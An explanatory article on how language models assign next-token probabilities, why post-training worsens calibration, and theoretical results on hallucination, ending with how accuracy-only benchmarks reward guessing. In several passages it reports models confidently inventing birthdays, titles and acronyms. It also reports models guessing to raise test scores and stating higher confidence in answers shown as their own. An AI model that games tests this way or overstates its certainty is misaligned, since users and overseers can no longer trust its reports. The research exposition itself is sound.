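# Language models as next-token predictors: how likely text becomes confident error and misdirected action

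## How a language model assigns probabilities to text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It writes by choosing one piece, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, as do many tools for summarising documents, writing software and sorting records. The method works as well as it does because likely text is very often true, or at least sensible, but sometimes it is neither. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination, and it usually reads as smoothly as a correct answer.

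A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and a large model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more. Given any text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution.

Probabilities for whole texts follow from it. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) sets out, the probability of a passage is the probability of its last token, given everything before it, times the probability of everything before it. The same split applies to the shorter passage, and so on back to the first token. The result is the chain rule:

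p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The product of many probabilities below 1 shrinks quickly. A passage of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, so a long text can have a tiny probability even when nothing is wrong with it. Although the model writes one token at a time, its computation for each token may still take later ones into account. Cao (2025) proves in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that next-token training can capture structure over much longer stretches of text.

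### From scores to a chosen word

In a simplified example, only three tokens can follow the text "The capital of Australia is". The model's last step produces a raw score for each, here 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne (the numbers are invented). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The three results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so Canberra's probability is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67.

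Before this step, the operator can divide all the scores by a number called the temperature. This keeps the tokens in the same order, but a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between their scores and concentrates probability on the top tokens, while one above 1 spreads probability more evenly.

| Next token | Score | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
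| Canberra | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

(Because of rounding, some columns add up to slightly more than 1.)

The program then picks a word by sampling from these probabilities. At temperature 1, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks Canberra if the number is below 0.67, Sydney if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and Melbourne otherwise. About one run in three therefore names the wrong capital. Once "Sydney" is in the text, every later token depends on it, and the passage may well go on to describe the parliament buildings there.

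Two common alternatives to sampling from the full vocabulary limit the randomness. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.9, and samples from that set. In the example, it drops Melbourne and leaves Canberra with a probability of 0.73 and Sydney with 0.27. The lecture slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* show that pure sampling from the full vocabulary can continue "The city of Paris is" with "accordion Tuesday gravel". This can happen because thousands of absurd tokens, though each is very improbable, together have a real chance of being drawn.

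### Pretraining

The scores come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position, the training program looks up the token that follows and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41, if the next word is Canberra, and about 2.41 if it is Melbourne. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores, to make the loss a little smaller, and repeats this throughout the text.

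Suppose that 70 of every 100 training passages with the same context continue the sentence with Canberra and 30 with Sydney. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to Canberra and 0.1 to Sydney has an average loss of 0.76. Assigning 0.7 and 0.3 reduces the loss to 0.61, the lowest possible. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text, regardless of which city is the capital.

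The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* reports token probabilities for the height of Mount Bartle Frere, Queensland's highest mountain. A 2016 survey put it at 1,611 metres, but many websites, including some government ones, still gave the old figure of 1,622. OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5 wrote the height as a "1", a comma and a three-digit token. For that last token, it gave "611" a probability of 75 per cent and "622" a probability of 24 per cent. Its successor GPT-4o gave "611" a probability of 99.3 per cent and produced the right height in 494 of 500 runs. When the blogger added a sentence before the question saying that a bank account held $1,622, the probability of "622" rose to 68 per cent. At a temperature near zero, that irrelevant sentence would have changed the model's answer from always right to always wrong. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was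 not misled by the bank balance, but it gave the outdated height when asked for a table of Australian states and their highest elevations.

Better training text would help with the mountain, although even flawless text leaves a pretrained model producing some false answers.

Still, a pretrained model's probabilities can be quite informative. Calibration measures this by comparing the probabilities with how often the outcomes are true. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of them are right. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, and it is weaker than accuracy. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

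Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why next-token training should produce calibrated models even though it doesn't explicitly target calibration. If a model assigns 70 per cent probability to its most likely answer for a class of questions but is right on only 60 per cent of them, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its loss. They prove that a model is calibrated if and only if no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that pretraining finds such improvements, and support this with partial proofs and considerable experimental evidence. In their experiments, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer, and compared the share of the largest group with how often that answer was correct. Nearly all the pretrained models, which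 had up to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly, but they were not when they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems. They suggest that a model can adjust the probability of an answer only if it can estimate that answer's likelihood before generating the first token, whereas step-by-step reasoning is meant to find answers the model can't work out that early.

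### Post-training

A pretrained model continues documents. Someone who types a question into it may get back four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, describe the usual steps. Developers first train the model on example instructions with good responses, using the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining but on a much more selective body of text. They then train it on a reward. People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the assistant to raise its predicted ratings. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic check for correctness.

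Training on a reward alone teaches the model to put all the probability on whichever response scores best, rather than to match the frequencies in some text, as cross-entropy does. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained distribution, so the result is a compromise between scoring well and staying close to that distribution.

An assistant still computes a next-token distribution and draws from it, but post-training has shifted that distribution towards what raters and graders preferred, so its probabilities no longer match the frequencies in any body of text. The popular description of language models therefore needs amending. The University of Florida Business Library's guide *Why Does AI Hallucinate?*, which a librarian wrote with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, calls them "probabilistic engines" that aim for the most likely next word. Anthropic's *The persona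 selection model* gives a more detailed account, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, which develops Claude, leaves open how complete this account is, including whether post-training also adds goals beyond producing plausible text.

Post-training worsens calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six openly available models before and after post-training on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. They sorted the models' probabilities for the answer options into ten bands, measured the gap between average probability and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands that contained more probabilities. All six models became more accurate but worse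 calibrated. For the small model Qwen3 4B, accuracy rose from 68 to 73 per cent, while the average gap grew from 4 percentage points to 24. For Gemma 3 4B, the gap grew from 6 points to 42. The largest of the six has 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's leading commercial models is unknown, although *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a report by OpenAI of the same trade-off.

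Researchers disagree about whether this counts as damage. Wagner and Abend think much of the literature has misread it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A model that gives each answer as often as it is likely to be right will be correct 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always gives the likelier answer will be correct 60 per cent of the time. An assistant trained for accuracy should therefore always give the likelier answer, so its probability for that answer is close to 1 by design and doesn't measure the chance that the answer is right. This argument seems correct, but post-training has still partly disconnected token probability from the chance of being right, which makes it less useful as a warning of error.

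### Three things called confidence

People use the word "confidence" for at least three things: the probability a model assigns to a token, an assured tone, and a percentage included in the model's answer.

Chat windows normally don't show token probabilities. In the example above, the model draws "Sydney" at a probability of 0.24, and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" sounds as certain as it would have at 0.99. The tone depends on which words are likely in that kind of text, and encyclopedias and textbooks seldom hedge. Wagner and Abend make a similar point with the birth date of the economist Mark Bils. One model may give only the date and another may add that it is unsure, even though both may produce that same date almost every time. Hedging words are also an unreliable measure of probability. Kejriwal (2026), in *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, reports on a study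 which found that chatbots often use "probably" and "likely" for different odds than people do.

When the assistant is asked how confident it is, the percentage it gives is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that training has exposed the model to how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right. Some of these habits carry over to the model. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models tend to round to the nearest 5 per cent, much as people do, and their stated confidence is too high on some sets of questions and too low on others. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that stated confidence scores differed between responses that gave the same answer to the same question.

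Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model a question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They changed only whether the answer appeared as the model's own or as the user's. Depending on how they asked, confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own.

For the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 points when confidence was measured by the probability of the token "true", 41 points when the model gave a percentage, and 45 when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". The last two figures call for some caution, because the test asked about all four options of every question, three of which are wrong, so a model that answers "95 per cent" every time does very badly. But giving high confidence whether or not an answer is right is also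 the problem at issue.

These results are in tension with *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference. It argues that the only theoretically sound way to get the probability of a real event from a language model is to have the model write it in its output. The paper has a point about what each number is supposed to mean, because a stated "70 per cent" is at least about the event. However, current models are bad at stating such probabilities.

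### Probable text and actual circumstances

According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a high probability means "typical, not correct". As an example, Wagner and Abend cite earlier research which found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. They also imagine a model that answers whether the Earth is flat in proportion to what American adults believe. It would maintain that the Earth is flat in roughly one conversation in ten, perhaps with complete confidence.

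Experiments with known odds show the same separation. Lovering (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated*, gave models simple situations, such as a roll of two dice, and found that word order affected the result. GPT-4o mini often favoured the first of two options whatever its odds, and Llama 3.1 8B often favoured the second. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, models did well on multiple-choice questions about probability, but when they had to complete a text that depended on the same odds, their next-token probabilities were often far from those odds. Association between words can even outweigh whether an event is possible. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance at distinguishing impossible events from merely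 unlikely ones. In one impossible sentence, a car got a parking ticket from "the brake", a word closely associated with cars even though a brake cannot issue tickets.

More data and larger models will surely close some of the gap, but part of it would remain even for a perfect predictor of text, because the text sometimes leaves out the circumstance that decides the outcome. For example, "The shop is open until six" is likely text both on an ordinary Monday and on a public holiday. If the text doesn't include the date, the prediction has to cover both.

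Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, turns this into a model small enough to solve by hand. It extends a longer paper by Corielli from the same month, *When is next-token prediction useful?*, which distinguishes the next token's probability given both the text and the surrounding circumstances (facts, intentions, physical conditions) from its probability given the text alone, averaged over all the circumstances that might lie behind the text. Training on text can at best recover this average, and the toy model assumes that it does so perfectly.

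The text in it consists only of 0s and 1s, and a hidden regime produces them. In one regime the symbols strictly alternate. In the other, each symbol is the toss of a fair coin. The predictor sees the symbols and never the regime. Let π be the probability, judging from the text so far, that the alternating regime is at work. The best possible prediction then gives the alternating symbol a probability of

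π × 1 + (1 − π) × ½ = ½(1 + π)

Suppose the text so far is 010101. Corielli allows the regime to switch occasionally, but for a rough figure, assume that it never does and that both regimes were equally likely at the start. Given the first symbol, the alternating regime is certain to produce the other five, while the coin has a 1 in 32 chance of doing so. That makes π equal to 32/33, or about 0.97, and the ideal predictor gives a 98.5 per cent chance that the next symbol is 0. If the coin is producing the symbols, the true chance is 50 per cent.

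The predictor is perfectly calibrated over text, since 98.5 per cent of all texts that begin 010101 continue with 0. But it is far too confident in the one case in 33 where there is a coin, because it gives the same probabilities there as in the other 32. Any forecaster, human or machine, who lacks a decisive fact is in this position, and Corielli's result does not depend on how the predictor works inside. Unlike a person in the room, though, a predictor confined to the text cannot see the coin being tossed. The proof does not show how many everyday questions are like this. Corielli expects fewer of them in programming, where the code, the tests and the error messages record most of the relevant circumstances.

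Changing the temperature does not help. At a temperature of 2, the predictor's 98.5 per cent falls to about 89, which is still far from the correct 50 if a coin is generating the symbols. In the alternating regime, where the next symbol is certain, its rate of wrong symbols rises from 1.5 to 11 per cent.

Evidence from outside the text can help, and the toy model gives a threshold for how reliable it must be. Suppose a source reports which regime is at work and is right with probability γ. A report of "coin" makes the coin the more probable explanation only if γ is greater than π. With π at 0.97, a source that is right 95 per cent of the time is not enough, because the alternating regime still has a probability of 63 per cent after the report. A source that is right 99 per cent of the time lowers this to 24 per cent, and only an infallible one removes the overconfidence completely. The calculation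 also assumes that the model has learned to treat the report as evidence. The same conditions apply to retrieval, which means fetching documents, for example by web search, for a model to use in its answer. A fetched page may share the question's subject and vocabulary but still lack the fact needed to answer it.

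## Unlisted birthdays: why error-free training data still yields false answers

The available text often omits a person's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", but the real date is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three invented titles, with three wrong years and two wrong universities.

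Training text contains mistakes, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would give false answers of this kind even if every statement in that text were true. Three of the researchers work at OpenAI and one, Santosh Vempala, works at Georgia Tech. *Nature* has since accepted a version of the paper, according to a Georgia Tech notice that shares the article's new title, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. The new title shifts the emphasis to how developers test models.

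### Writing a true statement and recognising one

The claim does not hold for every possible model. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites sentences from error-free training text. But both predict new text very poorly, and pretraining optimizes for prediction. So the proof has to show that a model that predicts text well will also produce errors.

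It does this by comparing the task of writing a valid statement with the task of deciding whether a statement is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. In this problem, a classifier, meaning a system that assigns items to categories, has to sort a set of statements into valid and invalid. Half of the statements are true and come from the training distribution, the source from which the training text was sampled. The other half are false and are picked at random from all the plausible false statements.

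Any language model can serve as this classifier. If the model gives a statement a probability above some threshold, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible false statements and the bars stand for the number of items in a set. In its simplest form, their main theorem is then:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

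The error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is false. The misclassification rate is the share of the pile that the same model sorts wrongly when used as a classifier. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

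The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Suppose a false statement lies above it, so the classifier wrongly accepts it. False statements fill half the pile in equal shares, so this one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile. Because it lies above the threshold, the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

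The classifier also wrongly rejects the true statements below the threshold, whose total probability in the training distribution is b. They make up b/2 of the pile, and doubling that gives b. By the definition of δ, the model's total probability for everything below the threshold is within δ of b. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − |V|/|E| − δ, is on false statements. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

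A single birthday shows how tight the theorem's bound can be. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday, and leave aside "I don't know" as a possible answer. There are 365 plausible statements, one of them true, and a sensible model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is slightly below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all 365. It is right about the false half of the examples and wrong about the true half, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No statement has a probability above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

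If the model instead puts all its probability on a single wrong date, δ is 1 and the right-hand side of the formula drops to 0, even though every answer is false. The theorem is therefore uninformative about an extremely overconfident model. It is also uninformative about a model that always answers "I don't know", which makes no errors but also has a δ of 1 when the training text gives dates.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

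A lot therefore depends on whether δ is small in real models. Suppose a model gives the statements above the threshold a total probability of 0.6, but they make up only 0.5 of the training distribution, so δ is 0.1. If we multiply the probability of each of these statements by a factor s and then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the cross-entropy loss changes at a rate of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 per unit of s when s is close to 1. Setting s slightly below 1 would therefore lower the loss. Once training has settled at a minimum, no such improvement is possible, so δ must be close to zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

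Nakkiran and colleagues made the same kind of argument for calibration in general. A small δ is a weaker property than full calibration because it concerns a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining.

The errors in the theorem come from fitting the distribution of text. The proof never uses the fact that a language model writes one token at a time, so it would apply equally to a system that produced whole documents at once, as long as that system fitted the distribution well. Kalai and colleagues stress this because people often blame hallucination on autocompletion. A model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with some date, and this can certainly add further errors.

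### Facts that appear once

The strength of the theorem depends on the misclassification rate, so it matters when a classifier has to fail. A classifier can learn the patterns in spelling, but birthdays have no pattern, and knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next one. Kalai and colleagues represent such arbitrary facts by choosing each person's birthday at random, independently of everyone else's. Training cannot depend on a birthday that the training text never mentions, so their proof can treat that birthday as if it were chosen after training finished. The model's probabilities for it are therefore no better than a guess.

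How often this happens depends on how many of the facts that come up in questions are missing from the training text. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but their share can be estimated with a method that goes back to Alan Turing and that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. In a sample, the share of items that occur exactly once is close to the probability that the next item will be new. This is because an item picked at random from the sample and treated as the latest arrival would look new only if it occurred once.

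The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, not counting "I don't know" as an answer, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose that of 1,000 training statements about birthdays, 800 concern people whose birthdays come up repeatedly, such as Albert Einstein, and 200 concern people whose birthday appears once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is then 20 per cent. If later questions follow the same frequencies as the training text, about 20 per cent of them will be about birthdays the model has never seen, and it will get nearly all of those wrong. The paper's rule of thumb is therefore that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts.

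The model may still get every singleton right. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every birthday it has seen, even once, and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher bound for calibrated models. The singletons matter because they indicate how much is missing from the training data.

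The exact statement holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training examples. The third term is large unless N is very large. For the 1,000 statements in the example, it exceeds 2, so there is no guaranteed minimum error rate. With a million statements it is about 0.12, and a singleton rate of 20 per cent gives a guaranteed minimum error rate below 8 per cent, even if δ is zero. With a hundred million it falls to about 0.015, and the guaranteed minimum rises to 18 per cent. So "at least 20 per cent" is a fair summary for very large collections of text but only a rough expectation for smaller ones.

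Country capitals are at the opposite extreme. There are only about two hundred, and each appears many times in ordinary text, so their singleton rate is practically zero. The theorem gives no reason to expect a pretrained model to get them wrong.

### Patterns that a model cannot capture

Some errors occur even though the training text shows the pattern plainly. Kalai and colleagues attribute these to poor models. Their clearest example is the trigram model, the standard language model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it has to give the same probabilities for the next word. Moving probability from "his" to "her" helps with the first sentence and hurts equally with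 the second. If the two sentences are equally common, at least half the model's answers are wrong, however much training text it has.

A separate theorem covers questions with exactly one right answer among C choices:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

The term opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach. For the trigram model, C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the bound is 1/2. The formula does not contain δ, so it holds whether or not the model is calibrated.

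Counting letters is a more recent case. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Meta's assistant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The task is hard partly because the models receive the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as seems likely, V3's errors came from a weakness in the model rather than in the data.

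Kalai and colleagues mention other sources of error more briefly. Some problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, and some questions are unlike anything in the training text. The training text also contains mistakes, such as the outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere.

### The 2024 theorem and invented references

The singleton bound predates the 2025 paper and comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). Their example of an arbitrary fact is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that writes whole posts like this one will mostly describe lunches that never took place.

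Kalai and Vempala prove that, for such facts, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. If half of lunch posts appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunch posts it writes. The theorem assumes that the model writes without a prompt, that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, and that the training text gives no clue to which unseen facts are true. The 2025 paper extended the analysis to questions and "I don't know" answers, and connected it to classification.

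Calibration here refers to facts rather than tokens. Kalai and Vempala observe that a trigram model is naturally well calibrated token by token. Hallucination was never a serious problem with these models, though, because they mostly produced gibberish.

The theory does not explain well why chatbots have often invented books and articles. A real publication seldom appears just once in a large collection of web text. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to be listed on its author's CV, on university pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala accept that there is therefore no statistical reason why pretraining should make a model invent references. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, since a model's parameters have to store much more than titles. Kalai's dissertation is probably not a singleton either, so the singleton rate may not explain the three invented titles that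 the 2025 paper presents as a more elaborate example of hallucination.

### Testing the prediction

Testing the theory on a commercial model is hard because outsiders can't count how often each fact appears in its training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used models small enough to control completely. They took facts from the film database IMDb, each a row of six entries (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year). They repeated each fact a random number of times, which let them set the share of facts that appeared only once. They trained bigram models, which predict each entry from the one before it, on 10,000 of these rows and had each model write 10,000 new rows. As the share of single-appearance facts rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

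The direction matches the theory's prediction, but the size needs explaining. With only single-appearance facts, a calibrated model should be wrong nearly all the time. A rate of 50 per cent is compatible with the bound only because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the share of single-appearance facts. Bigram models are also poor models in the sense above. They predict the film from the co-star alone, without using the actor, so they can join parts of several true rows into a false one, which may explain some of the increase.

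Miao and Kearns also took four small, older models built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, and trained them further on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. To worsen calibration on purpose, they then showed the model T5-Small 5 per cent of its examples ten times each late in training. As the theory allows, its hallucination rate fell by about 40 per cent while its miscalibration rose. Its accuracy on direct questions hardly changed.

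The headline figure of 40 per cent does not apply to the two GPT-2 models in the experiment, which are closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is. Repeating examples late in training made them hallucinate more. They improved only when the repetition came at the start, and then by 8 to 10 per cent. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start to bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. The test was not fully independent either, since its reviewers were evidently Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory. The published version names them as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology".

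### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. The bound covers calibrated models and arbitrary facts, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. As a counterexample, the 2025 paper describes a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, rejects the claim of inevitability outright, "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

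Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the main assumptions of the 2024 theorem and prove that any model which gives some probability to statements outside its training text almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. Under those assumptions, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If unseen statements outnumber all facts by a thousand to one, any unseen statement the model picks has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of being false. Collecting more text doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing statements that the text doesn't contain.

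This result depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption suits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can write a correct sum it has never seen. The framework also defines a statement as true only if it belongs to the source of the training text, so for a model trained on samples of Wikipedia, a correct fact that is absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new statements.

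Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, take a different approach that uses no statistics. They treat a language model as a program that gives one answer to each question, and they assume that each question has exactly one correct answer. By their definition, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training. They then put all models of the current kind, at every stage of training, in one numbered list and all possible questions in another. The table shows the start of such lists, with invented answers.

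| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | yes | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The bottom row is built from the diagonal. The correct answer to question 0 is defined to differ from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 from model 1's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. In a variant that requires more than two possible answers, the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of models 0 through n, so each model is wrong on infinitely many questions. Xu and colleagues extend the result to any computable language model, showing that for each one there is a set of correct answers on which it fails.

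The proof is valid, but it constructs the correct answers from the models' own answers, and it doesn't show that questions about birthdays or chemistry have answers of this kind. A model could also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely err in practice, because those questions could all be ones nobody asks, such as questions longer than a million words. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger result, in which every model fails on infinitely many questions when judged against a single set of acceptable answers. It still argues that hallucinations can become negligibly rare with enough data and suitable algorithms.

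*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, published later the same year (2025), replies that such reassurance assumes the training data represent the situations in which people will use the model. In an open world, it argues, no finite past can guarantee correct answers in an unlimited future. This seems right, and a model in an unfamiliar situation may also misjudge when to abstain. But we can infer very little from the lack of a guarantee about how often errors will occur. The paper acknowledges that people hallucinate too by this standard, since they also generalise wrongly from experience.

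Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" counts as wrong whenever it isn't the one correct answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, studies systems that may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". Such a system can avoid every error by always abstaining, so the question is how much it can answer without ever being wrong. In arithmetic with both addition and multiplication, no computer program that always finishes with one of the three replies can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one. A program that always replies and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that mathematicians could in principle settle. A program that searches for a proof or a disproof can settle all of these, but it runs forever on statements that have neither. In arithmetic with addition alone, a program can settle every statement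 correctly.

Imamura's result covers the worst case and does not estimate how often real models err. It does show what is missing from the database-and-calculator example, where the system avoids hallucination by refusing nearly every question people would want to ask. A useful assistant has to answer far more questions and recognise which ones it can't answer.

DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training, and the question told it to give the birthday only if it knew it, but it still produced three dates. A bound on pretrained models can explain why it had no reliable date to give, but not why it answered anyway. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers train their models to do well on, most of which give no credit for "I don't know".

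## Factual quizzes: why models guess when they do not know

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None mentioned the Production Guild of Great Britain, which uses these initials, replied "I don't know", or asked where the user had come across the abbreviation. The *Nature* version of their paper opens with this example and argues that the tests developers care about reward such answers.

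### Why a guess pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 10 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even a birthday picked at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns more on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

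A test scored only on accuracy can rank a model that guesses above one that knows just as much but abstains when unsure. For example, suppose two models each know the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the remaining 600. The other guesses, with a 10 per cent chance of being right each time, and gets 60 more right and 540 wrong. The guessing model ranks higher, with 46 per cent accuracy against 40 per cent.

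Something similar happened with two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They asked the questions once alone and once with an added note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
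|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the bare questions, o4-mini gave more correct answers than GPT-5-mini, but also almost four times as many wrong ones. With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, so its lower accuracy on the bare questions came from abstaining more often rather than from a lack of knowledge. The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer about 62 more questions in every hundred and get about 6 more right, a success rate of roughly 9 per cent on the extra guesses.

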